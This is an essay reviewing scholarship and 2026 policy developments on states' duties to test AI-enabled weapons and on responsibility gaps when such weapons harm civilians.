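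Restraint might also weaken deterrence. Between the world wars, Britain and France adopted a fairly relaxed military posture, partly to avoid provoking Germany. According to Jervis, both sides could easily have felt secure if Germany had been content with its position, but it was not. Reassurance that calms a frightened rival can embolden an ambitious one, and a government often does not know which it faces. Regan and Davidovic accept that a state must still signal enough strength to discourage an attack. Most of what they ask for is compatible with that. A state can say that it will defeat an invasion without claiming overwhelming superiority, and it can publish a test procedure without revealing much about the weapon.

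Sharing safety methods is riskier because, as Regan and Davidovic concede, a rival could use them to field more reliable weapons sooner. They leave each state to weigh that danger against the danger of a rival's unsafe weapons. Whether a state should share probably depends on the method. Knowing how to shut down a runaway system would hardly help an attacker, but a technique that makes target recognition work in snow could help a great deal. That technique might also spare civilians the rival's weapon would otherwise have hit, and those civilians must also count in a theory of just war.

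### The events of 2026

Official American statements in 2026 went against the article's advice. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that President Trump has described staying ahead of China as what counts most in AI. The website that carries the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists "Lead the World in AI" first among its top priorities. Both statements are about AI in general, not weapons, but Regan and Davidovic note that rivals may feel threatened by either.

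The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026. The command matches none of the remedies. It need not threaten anyone, and it could even make American practice more consistent. But a rival that notices both the deadline and the cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office has some reason to expect haste.

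By contrast, during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The incident channel closely resembles the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

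The two governments evidently still need to work on shared definitions, since they published different names for the dialogue. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

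After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement resembles the limits on use that Regan and Davidovic propose, and it covers far more than nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included it, so it has all the weaknesses that Desjardins identified. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, which the officer in the earlier grain-truck example would meet.

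In Geneva on 21 November, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons, similar to the "rules of the road" in the article. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Without them, an agreement would do little to calm the fears that lead states to rush, because their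 programmes are among those that other states have most reason to fear.

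## Who answers for foreseeable failures, and how others have used the argument

Regan and Davidovic place both duties on states but give no account of blame, punishment or compensation when a state breaches them. If an army fields target-recognition software without testing it, and an officer who relies on the software destroys a grain truck, their argument implies that the state did wrong by fielding the software. They do not discuss whether the officer shares the blame, or whether anyone owes the driver's family money.

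Cases like this can produce a responsibility gap, in which no person seems properly answerable for a harm because a machine's behaviour came between a human decision and its result. The officer had no particular reason to doubt the software, the programmer never chose the target, and nobody can punish a program.

### Fault before anyone fires

The article allows the inference, which Regan and Davidovic do not draw themselves, that people can be to blame for the failures of AI-enabled weapons even though those failures are hard to predict. People can foresee a kind of failure without being able to foresee each instance of it. Similarly, a landlord who never has the wiring inspected is at fault from the day he lets his flats, even though he can't know which one will catch fire.

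Suppose the software leads to an attack on a civilian vehicle in 1% of strikes, and the errors are independent. Over 200 strikes, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A state planning 200 strikes should expect about two errors, even though it cannot predict which strikes will go wrong. A state that skipped testing does not know whether the rate is 1% or 10%, and failing to find out is part of what it did wrong.

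So a state that fields an untested weapon is at fault before any operator acts, even if the weapon happens to work. The October 2023 report supports this inference. In it, Davidovic and Regan write that AI-enabled weapons are subject to "normal accidents", the kind of failure that complex, tightly connected systems such as nuclear power plants are prone to. A state that accepts this description can hardly claim to be surprised by such an accident.

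The inference does not cover every case. If an army skips its snow trials and the weapon then kills civilians because of a fault those trials would not have exposed, the state has breached its duty, but the breach did not cause the deaths. If a state tests honestly, finds an error rate of 1%, reasonably judges it acceptable and fields the weapon, it has breached no duty, but civilians will probably still die. The state may still owe their families compensation, but that needs an argument the article does not supply.

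Blaming the state also leaves much of the responsibility gap open until someone works out which individual was at fault. It might be the minister who set the deadline, the official who waived the tests or the general who asked for the waiver.

### Sharing out responsibility

Patrick Taylor Smith, also of the Stockdale Center, had proposed a way to share out responsibility five months before the article appeared. In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), he considers an autonomous weapon that attacks indiscriminately even though everyone involved took reasonable care. If responsibility depends on what each individual did wrong, nobody is responsible. Smith instead holds that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to her, much as institutions in John Rawls's theory of justice settle each person's share of income and wealth.

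One of Smith's examples is a drone that clears a room before soldiers enter. Using sensors such as radar and lidar, it classifies someone inside as a combatant and kills that person within a split second. Smith thinks it would be unfair to place the whole burden on the commander, who could not have followed the calculation or intervened in time. He adds that institutions shape what soldiers can perceive and do through the equipment they supply. Civilians also need more assurance of protection than the good character of individual soldiers, and only institutions can provide it.

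Smith then distinguishes several ways of holding people to account. The company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and others face criminal charges or public disgrace. He decides who should bear what by using Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant would want designers, defence officials and politicians to answer for the weapon too, but would not let the lieutenant off completely, because they might instead be someone who has to answer for the lieutenant's choices.

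Smith would spread responsibility across several activities, including testing, though he does not specify a penalty for anyone. He has seen simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics and that indirectly influence which weapons the military buys. They contained no civilians. He finds it unfair that the consultants escape responsibility while a new lieutenant faces all of it.

Smith's account fits well with the duty to test, because it offers a way to decide who pays when a state breaches that duty. It also covers a state that tested honestly and still killed civilians, since an institution can assign a duty to compensate without finding anyone at fault. But a careful engineer does not become blameworthy because the company has to pay, so a critic who wants to know who *deserves* blame will think the gap is still there. Smith partly anticipates this objection by calling his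 account a supplement to individual responsibility.

The veil also seems to leave out the victims. Smith asks what people would choose if they did not know their place in the system that produces and uses the weapon, and his examples are officers, executives and politicians. The driver of the grain truck has no place in that system. If people behind the veil knew they might also be the driver, they would probably insist on more generous compensation, and perhaps on letting outsiders decide who pays it.

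### Davidovic's later work

Davidovic took up the subject herself in *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI* (2025). Her firm's announcement of the paper, Werner's *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility* (2025), describes several kinds of responsibility gap, with causes ranging from opaque algorithms to decisions spread across many people. She proposes addressing them through technical transparency, human oversight and organisational design.

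Separating the causes makes sense because they need different remedies. A clearer display might help an officer who can't tell why the software flagged a truck. It wouldn't help if five offices each approved one component and none approved the whole weapon. In that case, the military would need to put someone in charge of the whole weapon.

Davidovic wants militaries to assign clear responsibility to both individuals and institutions at every stage, from development and deployment to review after an operation. This goes beyond the 2023 article, which does not cover who should answer for failures the tests miss.

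In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Davidovic turns to the people who work with the weapon. She argues that the phrases most policy proposals rely on, such as "meaningful human control", are too vague to act on. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she is a senior researcher, policymakers should specify why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they want and what the policy governs.

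The grain truck example shows why the officer's purpose matters. An officer whose job is to catch the software's mistakes needs time and some independent source of information, such as a second camera. If the military puts an officer there only so that somebody can take the blame, it will see no need to provide either. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person used this way a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

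Davidovic has since become more doubtful that people can still exercise judgment in some uses of AI. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), she argues that agents based on large language models, which militaries are deploying for intelligence analysis and battle management, threaten human judgment in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. She thinks this threat may be impossible to mitigate. If she is right, a state could test such an agent thoroughly and still be at fault for fielding it, because the state would know beforehand that its officers might no longer be making the decisions.

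### What a commander should have known

In military law, the doctrine of command responsibility already makes a commander criminally liable for violations by subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and could have intervened but did not. A contribution to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* at West Point questions whether this is fair when the commander is using AI-enabled weapons, because it is unclear what she can reasonably foresee.

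The duty to test helps here because test results change what a commander can foresee. If testers have cleared the software only for deserts, a commander who sends it into a snowy forest has been warned. If nobody tested it in snow and nobody told her that, more of the blame belongs to the people who fielded it. The same contribution reports that the Defense Innovation Board, which proposed the Pentagon's AI principles, expected the United States to hold commanders responsible for "voluntary, intentional and informed" uses of AI. A commander without test results can hardly make an informed decision to use the weapon.

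Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt command responsibility by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". They prefer this to strict liability, which would not require proof of fault. Their proposal addresses the doctrine's usual requirement that a subordinate committed a crime, which software cannot do. Courts would still have to decide what the commander should have known.

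Honest mistakes are also hard to prosecute, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that mistakes in targeting will always leave a gap in accountability. Even if she is right about mistakes in battle, prosecutors would still have to connect those mistakes to decisions that officials and engineers made years earlier.

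### Can liability begin with the design?

Lubin wants international law to pay more attention to those earlier decisions. He divides preparation for war into four kinds and matches each with a rule of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) that applies at least partly in peacetime.

| Preparation | Example | Peacetime rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms development | Designing and stockpiling weapons | Article 36 weapons review | Several military powers have not joined the treaty |
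| Prepositioning | Gathering troops in southern England before D-Day | Keep military sites away from crowded areas | Nobody has tried applying it to systems placed abroad |
| Intelligence | Drawing up target lists before a war | Take constant care to spare civilians | Its exact meaning is uncertain |
| Training | Writing rules of engagement | Teach soldiers the law of war | The treaties say little about how |

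To show how violations can begin in peacetime, Lubin invents Emberstrike, a fleet of semi-autonomous drones meant for a contested city. Its developers train it mostly on data from past battles in open countryside. In the city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas or clearing debris as threats. A human is supposed to authorise each strike, but the alerts come far faster than anyone can check them, so commanders start approving strikes on incomplete information.

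Lubin says he deliberately exaggerated Emberstrike's flaws, but Emberstrike is still a good test of the 2023 article. An urban trial with real users, as Regan and Davidovic recommend, would probably have exposed both the false alarms and the overloaded commanders.

Lubin finds that existing law does little to regulate design decisions like these. The UN Charter prohibits threats and uses of force, so moving ammunition to a border might violate it. Choosing the wrong training data is much harder to classify as a threat or use of force, and Lubin considers even the rules on threats underdeveloped.

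International criminal law covers some peacetime conduct, including planning aggression, but a careless engineer commits neither that crime nor genocide. War crimes include more ordinary wrongdoing, but they require a link to an armed conflict. Private companies also do much of the design work, and Lubin thinks holding them criminally liable under international law is nearly impossible.

Article 36 looks more promising, because states carry out most weapons reviews in peacetime. However, the United States, India, Iran and Israel are not parties to the protocol that contains it, and scholars dispute whether its duty to review weapons binds them anyway. The article covers any "weapon, means or method of warfare", which may leave out software that only gives advice. Lubin counts 174 parties to the protocol, but only a handful have publicly acknowledged carrying out reviews. Regan and Davidovic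 ask for much more than the treaty does, because their duty binds every state and covers advisory software.

Lubin ends by asking, without answering, whether a state's responsibility, or even an individual's criminal liability, could begin at the design phase. The question can be understood in at least two ways. A court could wait until a weapon has killed someone unlawfully and then trace the harm back to the weapon's designers. Or the law could punish dangerous design before anyone is hurt, as it punishes drunk driving even when there is no crash. The first seems much easier to defend. The second would require outsiders to inspect secret military software in peacetime, which states are unlikely to allow.

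It may also be hard to find a guilty designer. Emberstrike's engineers were careless to choose rural data because they were building a drone for a city. But another team might choose rural data for a rural drone, and an army might send that drone into a city years later. Neither the data nor the drone would have been defective for its original purpose. The official who approves the new use may be the first person who could notice the mismatch, so it would often be fairer to start with that official than with the engineers. Regan and Davidovic's first duty also applies at this point, since a state breaches it by deploying an untested weapon, not by designing a bad one.

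### How others have cited the article

Lubin makes only light use of Regan and Davidovic. One footnote lists their October report among eight works on just preparation for war, and another cites the article for the assumption that unjust preparation may lead to unjust wars. He does not discuss either of the duties they describe. He believes he is the first American law professor to mention jus ante bellum in an American legal journal. Regan is also an American law professor, but the article does not contradict Lubin's claim because it appeared in a journal about big data.

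Helkala and colleagues briefly cite the article for its treatment of preparation and testing in their June 2023 introduction to the journal collection. OODA Loop's *On AI-Enabled Weapons and the Just Preparation for War* reproduces material from the October report for trade readers, including the discussion of confidence-building measures.

Nobody appears to have published a sustained rebuttal. That is only weak evidence for the article's argument, because hardly anyone besides its authors seems to have examined it in detail.

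### Compliance and judgment

The most useful challenge comes from Lukas Filler, in a chapter on military AI in general. He argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that technical compliance is not the same as ethical judgment. His example, almost the reverse of Emberstrike, is an algorithm trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary. The algorithm still works as designed, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certification without considering the new setting.

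Filler worries that confidence scores and validation checks work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and that they did not choose it. This is a problem for Regan and Davidovic, because every test, legal review and certificate they require could give a commander another way to avoid responsibility. In the October report, they also suggest that weapons should record data about their own decisions. Filler agrees that such records are useful evidence, but a person still has to answer for what they show.

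Filler does not want commanders to avoid AI. He thinks a commander who chooses a slower human process, knowing it will kill more civilians, is not innocent either. He also wants rigorous testing and legal review. He thinks responsibility gaps come from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and this supports the inference about states that skip testing.

Filler divides responsibility according to authority. Developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgment in context, commanders for authorising the weapon's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. He gives testers no separate share, which is odd given how much he relies on testing. Commanders bear the most responsibility. He compares them to a US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because she failed to build a crew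 that could act responsibly without her.

Regan and Davidovic can reply that they ask for more than compliance. They want commanders to have values-based trust in a weapon, the kind a soldier has in a comrade, and they say that testing and legal review can provide it only "partly". A certificate would therefore not meet their standard.

The reply is incomplete, because a weapon that meets every ethical requirement in its specification still does not exercise judgment. Filler points out that an algorithm can estimate the physical damage to a religious site but cannot evaluate the cultural or spiritual injury. Regan and Davidovic would do better to extend values-based trust to the people behind the weapon. Smith observes that a soldier who uses a drone trusts the institutions that designed and tested it. If an officer knows that the testers care about civilian lives and have refused to approve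 dangerous weapons before, she has a reason beyond the error rate to trust their work. She would still have to decide for herself whether to destroy a missile launcher parked beside a shrine.
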